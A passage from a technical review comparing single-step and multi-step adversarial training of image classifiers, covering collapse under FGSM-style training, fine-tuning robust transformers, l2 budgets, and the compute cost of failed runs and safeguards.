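Wide networks seem more prone to collapse. De Jorge and colleagues repeated their budget sweep with WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels. N-FGSM was still the best single-step method for the compute it used, and its default settings worked in most cases. But on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it needed noise of up to 4ε instead of 2ε. On SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255, shortening the step to 8/255 worked better than adding noise.

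GradAlign was harder to adapt. On CIFAR-100, de Jorge and colleagues had to strengthen its penalty at budgets from 6/255 to 12/255 to prevent collapse. On SVHN, they found no competitive setting at budgets of 6/255 and above, because some or all runs ended up close to predicting one class for every image. A stronger penalty didn't help, which suggests that the problem was too much flattening.

It is much less clear whether width also changes the gap that remains without collapse. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, RS-FGSM was 0.9 points ahead of PGD in Li and colleagues' experiment with a wide network, while N-FGSM was about two points behind PGD-10 on the narrower PreAct ResNet-18. But the experiments also used different single-step methods and recipes, so width may not have affected the gap at all.

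Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer, so depth isn't necessary for it. But the network's design can change the perturbation budget at which collapse happens. De Jorge and colleagues used plain FGSM to train VGG-16, a 16-layer network without a ResNet's shortcut connections, on CIFAR-10. It reached 44.00% robust accuracy at 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255, whereas PreAct ResNet-18 had already collapsed at 8/255.

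Despite this extra stability, VGG-16 was less accurate than PreAct ResNet-18 when trained with N-FGSM at 8/255. It reached 44.30% robust accuracy and 72.01% clean accuracy, compared with 48.12% and 80.58% for PreAct ResNet-18. Several VGG-16 results have a standard deviation of exactly zero, which suggests they come from a single run.

The activation function might matter too. Singh and colleagues cite earlier findings that smooth activations such as GELU make adversarially trained networks more robust. Smooth activations might help single-step training in particular, because noise would change the gradient less abruptly than it did in the single-layer ReLU network that collapsed. The ConvNeXt experiments use GELU throughout, so they can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the design. Isolating that effect would require training the same network with each activation, using both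 single-step and multi-step training.

### Fine-tuning a robust transformer

The largest set of paired comparisons comes from fine-tuning, where training starts from a network that is already robust on another dataset. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* started from two image transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, that had learned to resist attacks on ImageNet at 4/255. The study fine-tuned them on Caltech256 (everyday objects), Stanford Dogs (dog breeds), Oxford Flowers102, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with all images resized to 224 by 224 pixels. It compared plain FGSM, without a random start or a penalty, with PGD-7 in four types of fine-tuning:

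- Full fine-tuning updates every weight.
- Linear probing updates only the final layer.
- BitFit updates the final layer and the biases, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs.
- Adapter inserts small new layers and trains them together with the final layer.

FGSM didn't collapse in any of the 60 settings at 4/255 and 8/255. The table compares it with PGD-7 under a PGD-10 attack. Each row covers 20 pairs of models, one for each combination of dataset and fine-tuning type:

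| Network and budget | FGSM's average robust accuracy | FGSM's average clean accuracy | Pairs in which FGSM was no more than one point behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, 4/255 | 0.39 points lower | 0.35 points higher | 18 of 20 |
| Swin-B, 8/255 | 1.39 points lower | 1.21 points higher | 7 of 20 |
| ViT-B/16, 8/255 | 1.85 points lower | 1.27 points higher | 1 of 20 |

At 4/255, FGSM matches PGD-7 to within one point in nearly every setting. At 8/255, FGSM is close but usually falls outside that margin, so the study's description of the two as "comparable" depends on a wider one. The scores are each run's peak robust accuracy on the test images. Using the peak slightly inflates the results for both methods and could hide a collapse late in training, although the study's accuracy curves for Caltech256 show none at these budgets.

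FGSM's shortfall was somewhat smaller under AutoAttack. Averaged across the four types of fine-tuning, it was 0.1 points at 4/255 and 0.5 at 8/255 on Stanford Dogs, and 0.5 and 0.4 on Oxford Flowers102. FGSM therefore shows no sign of the gradient masking that made some single-step methods look better under PGD than under AutoAttack. But the test used only 1,000 images, and individual differences ranged from a 1.5-point lead for FGSM to a 2.7-point deficit, so the test can't establish a match to within half a point.

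The random start and GradAlign did not improve robustness in this setting. On Caltech256 at 8/255, plain FGSM and FGSM with GradAlign both averaged 53.68%, and RS-FGSM averaged 53.28%. Plain FGSM was already stable, so the other two had no collapse to prevent.

At larger budgets, FGSM fell much further behind. The table shows PGD-7's lead in points on Caltech256 with Swin-B:

| Fine-tuning | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | FGSM first collapses at |
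|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.88 | 0.29 | 3.23 | 10.00 | both fail | 12/255 |
| Adapter | 0.24 | 0.92 | 4.52 | 10.27 | 19.80 | 16/255 |
| BitFit | 0.17 | 1.92 | 5.54 | 11.22 | 14.56 | 24/255 |
| Linear probing | 0.11 | 1.13 | – | 3.84 | 5.90 | no collapse up to 32/255 |

As in training from scratch, preventing collapse doesn't close the gap. With BitFit at 16/255, FGSM was stable but trailed PGD-7 by 11.22 points. With linear probing at 32/255, FGSM reached 5.01% and PGD-7 reached 10.88%. The study found that as the budget grew, FGSM's perturbations pointed in increasingly different directions from PGD-7's and became weaker relative to them.

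### Why a pretrained start might help

A robust pretrained network's loss is probably already close to linear around each image, so a single step is a good attack from the first batch. Fine-tuning then has to keep the loss close to linear, which may be easier than making it so from random weights. Fine-tuning is also usually shorter than training from scratch, which leaves less time for a collapse.

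The study itself emphasises a different reason, that updating fewer weights limits how much the network can change. Linear probing keeps the features fixed, so the network can't develop anything like the noise-amplifying filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found after a collapse. The order in which the four types collapsed fits this explanation, since full fine-tuning collapsed at the smallest budget and linear probing never did.

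The evidence that pretraining itself helps is weaker. As a control, the study trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Caltech256 at 8/255, and FGSM's robust accuracy fell to nearly zero by the end while PGD's held up. The study didn't use a transformer for the control because training one from scratch took too long. On CIFAR-10, a transformer had reached only 26% training accuracy after 40 epochs. The control therefore changed both the network and the starting weights. A ResNet-50 with robust pretraining would have separated their effects.

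Much of the robustness may also have come from earlier multi-step training, and FGSM may only have preserved it. The starting weights came from ARES 2.0, a collection of robust models. Its developers probably used the recipe in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which trains transformers with PGD-3 at 4/255. If so, the results show that one step is enough to adapt a multi-step model at small budgets, but they don't show whether a model pretrained with single-step training would do as well.

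Combining FGSM and PGD worked at least as well as using PGD throughout. On Stanford Dogs, training covered the final layer first and then the whole network. Using FGSM for the first stage and PGD for the second gave 65.73% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 64.64% for PGD in both stages and 64.56% for FGSM in both. At 8/255, the figures were 37.35%, 36.56% and 35.34%. The combination's lead over PGD in both stages is about one point and could be chance, but PGD evidently wasn't needed in the first stage.

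### A budget on total length

Every comparison so far limits the change to each input value separately. An l2 budget instead limits the overall length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. A gradient step under this budget moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of along its sign:

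$$\delta = \eta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad\text{then shrink } \delta \text{ to length } \varepsilon \text{ if it is longer}$$

Here η is a random starting point within the budget, and g is the gradient at the shifted image. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) compared this single step, using α = 1.5ε, to seven-step PGD in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained ResNet-50 for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1 and on Restricted ImageNet with ε = 3, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broad categories such as dogs and fish.

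Goodwin and colleagues then tested each network at a range of budgets, using 20-step PGD with ten restarts. On both datasets, the one-step networks were more accurate at small test budgets and the seven-step networks were more accurate at large ones. Only the CIFAR-10 comparison is controlled, because for Restricted ImageNet they used a seven-step network that another group had already trained.

The crossover looks like the effect of a weaker training attack. A network trained on less damaging perturbations usually loses less accuracy on clean and slightly altered images, but is less robust to strong attacks. One-step ConvNeXt-T and the FGSM-tuned transformers show the same pattern, with slightly higher clean accuracy and slightly lower robustness than their multi-step counterparts. In these cases, part of the robustness gap may reflect a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness,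 and a slightly larger training budget might reduce it. The crossover also means that a study could favour either method through its choice of test budget.

Neither l2 budget was large by the standards of the earlier comparisons. If the perturbation is spread evenly over the image, a length of 1 changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 4.6/255, and a length of 3 changes each value in a 224 by 224 image by about 2/255. De Jorge and colleagues found that FGSM training can collapse under l2 budgets too, but mostly when they are much larger than those researchers normally test. Goodwin and colleagues' one-step networks may have stayed robust because their budgets were too small to cause collapse.

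### Image size or perturbation budget

Single-step training probably comes close to multi-step training on ImageNet mostly because the budgets used there are small. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, N-FGSM trailed PGD-10 by 1.20 points, or 1.8% of PGD-10's accuracy. On ImageNet at the same budget, one-step training trailed two-step training by 1.1 points, or 2.3%, even though two-step training is a less demanding reference than ten-step training. The networks and test attacks differ, but these results don't suggest that a match is easier on ImageNet at the same budget.

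Larger images don't seem to prevent collapse. Plain FGSM was stable at 6/255 on CIFAR-10 in both budget sweeps, but on ImageNet in only one of the two studies.

The fine-tuning results separate the two factors more cleanly, because the network and image size stay the same while the dataset and budget change. For Swin-B, PGD-7's average lead in points was:

| Dataset | 4/255 | 8/255 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
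| Caltech256 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | −0.33 | 1.15 | 1.48 |
| Oxford Flowers102 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 1.60 | 0.93 |

Doubling the budget increased PGD-7's lead on every dataset, by one point on average. The dataset mattered about as much, since the largest and smallest leads differed by just over one point at either budget. The lead was largest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at both budgets, even though the network received all images at the same size. Something else about these two datasets must be responsible, perhaps the lack of fine detail in images enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels.

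Image size may still matter more at larger budgets. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B on 224-pixel images at 4/255 and tested it on larger versions of the same photographs. Going from 224 to 320 pixels raised its robust accuracy from 66.9% to 68.4% at a test budget of 2/255, but lowered it from 30.4% to 27.9% at 8/255. Extra pixels give the network more detail and the attacker more values to change, and at 8/255 the attacker gained more. The small gap at 4/255 on ImageNet may therefore not hold at 8/255, where none of these ImageNet studies varied the number of training steps.

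## How much computation is saved once failed runs are counted

In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, a single training run of N-FGSM takes 28% as long as one of PGD with weight averaging, and a run of LIET takes 37% as long. If a method sometimes collapses, getting a usable model takes more than one run on average, which can erase the saving.

### Passes per batch

De Jorge and colleagues compared training costs by counting forward-and-backward passes through the network, ignoring cheap operations such as adding noise. The table adds multi-step training to their count:

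| Training | Passes per batch | Cost relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, RS-FGSM, N-FGSM | 2 | 1 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| SSAT | about 3 | 1.5 |
| MultiGrad | 4 | 2 |
| GradAlign | equivalent to about 6 | 3 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 4 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 5.5 |

MultiGrad is a single-step method that computes the gradient at three random points around the image. Free training needs only one pass per update, but de Jorge and colleagues ran it for 96 epochs instead of 30, so it took 1.6 times as much computation as FGSM.

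De Jorge and colleagues describe PGD-10 as needing ten times as much computation as N-FGSM. That is right for the attack alone, but both methods also need a pass to update the weights, so the ratio for all of training is 5.5 (11 passes to 2). Measured times agree with the pass counts. Wong and colleagues found that an epoch of PGD-7 took 4.1 times as long as one of RS-FGSM, and Lin and colleagues found that PGD-10 took 5.4 times as long as N-FGSM.

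### Measured time and memory

Pan and Yao measured total training time and peak memory for 100 epochs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 time | Share of averaged PGD | Tiny-ImageNet time | Share of averaged PGD | Tiny-ImageNet memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 28% | 8,163 s | 29% | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 37% | 11,463 s | 40% | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 s | 38% | 11,200 s | 39% | 18.57 GB |
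| NuAT | 2,937 s | 42% | 15,309 s | 54% | 6.58 GB |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 80% | 35,944 s | 126% | 6.76 GB |
| Averaged PGD | 7,027 s | 100% | 28,573 s | 100% | 4.56 GB |

Averaged PGD took 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10. This is closer to the ratio expected for seven attack steps than for ten, so the benchmark probably used about seven. N-FGSM would save more time compared with PGD-10.

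The methods that come closest to averaged PGD in robustness save less time than N-FGSM. The penalties in LIET, FGSM-PGI and NuAT compare the network's outputs at two points, which takes extra computation. GradAlign's running time is also harder to predict from the pass count. It took 2.9 times as long as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 but 4.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was slower than multi-step training.

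PGD needs no more memory than N-FGSM, because each attack step can reuse the memory of the previous one. FGSM-PGI needs four times as much on Tiny-ImageNet, probably because it stores perturbations for individual training images. Storing one perturbation per image in single precision takes about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 and 4.8 GB for Tiny-ImageNet. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels it would take about 780 GB, so a user would have to keep the perturbations outside the graphics card or store them at lower precision.

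### What an average over seeds can hide

RS-FGSM averaged 43.09% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three seeds. If two runs did equally well and the third did worse, the two scored about 46.2% and the third about 36.9%. Plain FGSM scored a similar 37.28% when it collapsed during training but kept some robustness through weight averaging, so the third RS-FGSM run probably did the same.

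ELLE averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, probably because two runs succeeded and one fell to about 3%, so a single run would be unlikely to score close to the average. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM with the AAER penalty had a standard deviation of 11.65 points, larger than its average of 8.74%. Averaged PGD's standard deviation was at most 0.17 points on all three datasets.

A respectable average can also hide occasional failures. Suppose a method reaches 50.7% in 14 runs out of 15 and 7.5% in the other. Its average is 47.8%, the same as N-FGSM's in the benchmark. If users can recognise the failed run and repeat it, the method is almost three points better than N-FGSM, but otherwise they have a one-in-fifteen chance of ending up with a model that has almost no robustness.

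### Resetting the weights to their running average

Pan's safeguard is meant to rescue a collapsing run instead of repeating it. It resets the weights to their running average when held-out accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than eight points below its best. It waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five per run. The reset adds almost no computation, since the benchmark already measures this accuracy to choose a checkpoint. A full run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest cheaper methods and about two hours for PGD.

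Pan chose the eight-point threshold from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in every observed collapse it fell at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch. One run finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack with the eight-point threshold, but at 7.94% with a ten-point threshold, which reset the run an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated.

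The reset works only if the running average is still robust. Pan examined 11 CIFAR-10 benchmark runs in which the current weights had collapsed. The average never collapsed in seven of them, and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in the other four. On CIFAR-100, the average collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could examine, sometimes only one epoch after the current weights. Resets might therefore be less reliable on CIFAR-100, but Pan's final runs there never needed one.

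Resets also failed to make plain FGSM competitive, since it reached only 38.34%, about the same as with weight averaging alone. Pan's own method, run with strong penalties but without the separate pass for the clean image to save computation, collapsed with all three seeds despite the resets.

### How strong the evidence for the reset is

Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, and none of four collapsed with it. The results for individual seeds support only one prevented collapse, even though the totals differ by two.

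Seeds 1 and 2 collapsed without the safeguard. With it, seed 2 recovered after several resets (three according to the paper's text, four according to its table). Seed 1 also finished normally, but with no resets, so the safeguard can't have prevented its collapse. Pan notes that adding measurements to the training code changes the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse. Adding the safeguard probably had a similar effect here.

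Judging by its test scores, seed 1 also appears to be the collapsed run that kept 59.2% accuracy on the held-out images, so the safeguard would not have triggered. One of the two collapses was therefore of a kind that this safeguard can't detect.

Four runs are also too few to establish a low failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of four successes in a row is (1 − p)⁴. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level:

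$$(1-p)^4 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

Pan lists this 53% limit among the paper's weaknesses. It would take 29 successful runs in a row to show that the failure rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. The failure rate without the safeguard is just as uncertain, since two failures in four runs are consistent with any rate from about 7% to 93%.

### The cost of a usable model

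Suppose a run costs c and fails with probability p, and the user repeats it with new seeds until one succeeds. The first run always takes place, a second follows with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The expected cost is

$$c\,(1+p+p^2+\cdots)=\frac{c}{1-p}$$

This assumes that the user detects every failure, but only after paying for the full run. With the CIFAR-10 training times, the expected hours per usable model are:

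| Training | No failures | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 50% | Failure rate at which the saving over averaged PGD disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 72% |
| LIET | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 63% |
| Pan's method | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.40 | 2.10 | 46% |
| GradAlign | 1.56 | 1.73 | 2.08 | 3.12 | 20% |
| Averaged PGD | 1.95 | – | – | – | – |

These failure rates are hypothetical, except that half of Pan's runs did collapse without the safeguard. At that rate, a usable model would take 2.10 hours of training, slightly more than with averaged PGD. The method's twofold saving therefore depends on the safeguard working.

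LIET can fail more often and still save computation, and its small standard deviations suggest that none of its nine benchmark runs failed. The three CIFAR-10 runs alone would rule out only failure rates above 63%, which is also LIET's break-even point. If the failure rate is the same on all three datasets, nine successes lower that limit to 28%, and at that rate LIET would still use less computation than averaged PGD.

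The expected amount of computation is only an average. With a failure rate of 50%, one user in eight would still have no usable model after three runs. A user who starts all the runs at once would need five to have at least a 95% chance of getting a usable model.

Stopping failed runs early reduces the cost. If a failed run uses only a fraction f of the full computation, the expected cost becomes

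$$c\left(1+\frac{f\,p}{1-p}\right)$$

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a plain FGSM run took 7.89 minutes with early stopping and 12.37 without, so f was 0.64. Seed 2 in Pan's study showed signs of collapse around epoch 19 of 100. If every failure were visible that early, the unprotected method would take about 1.26 hours per usable model instead of 2.10. But seed 1's collapse would have been noticed only in the final test. If half of all failures were noticed that late, the method would take about 1.7 hours per usable model.

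A collapsed run can also produce a useful checkpoint. All 25 of Li and colleagues' long RS-FGSM runs collapsed, but in those that lasted beyond epoch 50, when the learning rate drops, the best checkpoint was consistently more robust than RS-FGSM's result on the usual 30-epoch schedule. Repeating such a run from the beginning would waste computation.

### The cost of detecting failures

The training loss doesn't reveal a collapse, so most checks use the kind of multi-step attack that single-step training was meant to avoid. The cost depends on how often the check runs and on how many images:

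- Wong and colleagues' check, a five-step attack on one training batch per epoch, adds less than 1% to the computation.
- The benchmark's ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images per epoch adds about 10% to the cost of N-FGSM.
- Li and colleagues test one batch every 20 batches. If the test uses ten steps, it adds about a quarter to the cost of RS-FGSM.

Li and colleagues accept this extra computation to repair a collapse quickly. Each burst of PGD-10 training lasts 20 batches and takes 220 passes instead of 40, which is still far less computation than a new run.

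Teymourian and colleagues propose a check, PertAlign, that needs no extra attack. It is the cosine between two gradients with respect to the image, one at the attack's starting point and one at the altered image. Training already computes the first for the attack and can get the second while updating the weights, with almost no extra computation. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. It might still miss a collapse like seed 1's, because the single-step and multi-step attack directions remained well aligned in that run.

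A final test on new images is therefore worthwhile. PGD-50-10 on 1,000 images takes about as much computation as five epochs of N-FGSM, or 5% of a 100-epoch run. Unusually high clean accuracy is another warning sign, and checking it takes no extra computation.

Missed failures make a method appear to need less computation than it does. Suppose half the runs fail and the check catches only half of those failures. Three-quarters of all runs then pass, so each accepted model takes an average of 1.4 hours with Pan's training time, but one in three accepted models isn't robust.

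### The cost of tuning

Searching for good settings can take more computation than repeating failed runs. Besides the four final runs on CIFAR-100, Pan lists 28 others with different settings. These took about 29 hours at 1.05 hours each, enough time for 15 runs of averaged PGD. Anyone who uses the published settings on CIFAR-100 can skip this search, but a new dataset might need another, since the best penalty weights differed among CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

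Teymourian and colleagues argue that tuning for each dataset and network defeats the purpose of fast adversarial training. They used the same settings for their own method, SORA, in all their experiments. PGD also needs some tuning, but poor settings are less likely to leave the network with no robustness.

### Spending the same computation on PGD

Instead of guarding against collapse, a user could spend the extra computation on a second gradient step. De Jorge and colleagues' results at 8/255, with 30 epochs for each method, allow a comparison by cost. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD-50-10, in per cent:

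| Training | Passes per batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 2 | 80.58 / 48.12 | 54.90 / 26.46 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 81.41 / 49.58 | 55.80 / 27.38 |
| MultiGrad | 4 | 82.33 / 47.29 | 56.84 / 25.96 |
| GradAlign | about 6 | 81.90 / 48.14 | 56.53 / 25.80 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 80.71 / 51.33 | 54.79 / 28.55 |

PGD-2 takes 1.5 times as much computation as N-FGSM and closes about 45% of the robustness gap between N-FGSM and PGD-10 on both datasets, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Training N-FGSM for more epochs helps much less. A far longer schedule raised its best CIFAR-10 checkpoint by only 0.36 points. GradAlign takes twice as much computation as PGD-2 and is less robust, so it makes little sense at this budget unless PGD-2 is unstable. PGD-3 would take twice as much computation as N-FGSM, and its robustness would probably fall between that of PGD-2 and PGD-10.

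PGD-2 can also fail, even at smaller perturbation budgets. On SVHN it was unstable at 8/255, where N-FGSM was stable, so failed runs add to the computation PGD-2 needs too.

Training PGD for fewer epochs is another option. Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes with RS-FGSM and in 17.5 minutes with PGD-7, which needed ten epochs. At those times, RS-FGSM would remain faster on average unless more than 64% of its runs failed. PGD-2 could complete about ten epochs in 6.3 minutes. If it also needed ten to reach 45%, it would take about as long as RS-FGSM, but Wong and colleagues didn't test this.

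The 45% target also favours RS-FGSM, because it is close to RS-FGSM's highest accuracy. PGD-7's full run took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for RS-FGSM, and ended 4.6 points higher. In that time, a user could train RS-FGSM five times and keep the best model. That would protect against collapse but would hardly raise robustness, since runs that don't collapse differ by only a few tenths of a point.

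The benchmark compares the strongest single-step methods with multi-step training at equal epochs, but not equal computation. In the 2,605 seconds LIET takes, averaged PGD could run for about 37 epochs. Averaged PGD's half-point lead on CIFAR-10 came after 100 epochs, and a shorter run might lose that lead. The shorter run might also perform almost as well, since PGD-7 trained well in 40 epochs with Wong and colleagues' accelerated schedule. Running averaged PGD for 37 epochs, with a learning-rate schedule adjusted to that length, would show whether LIET gives more robustness for the same computation.
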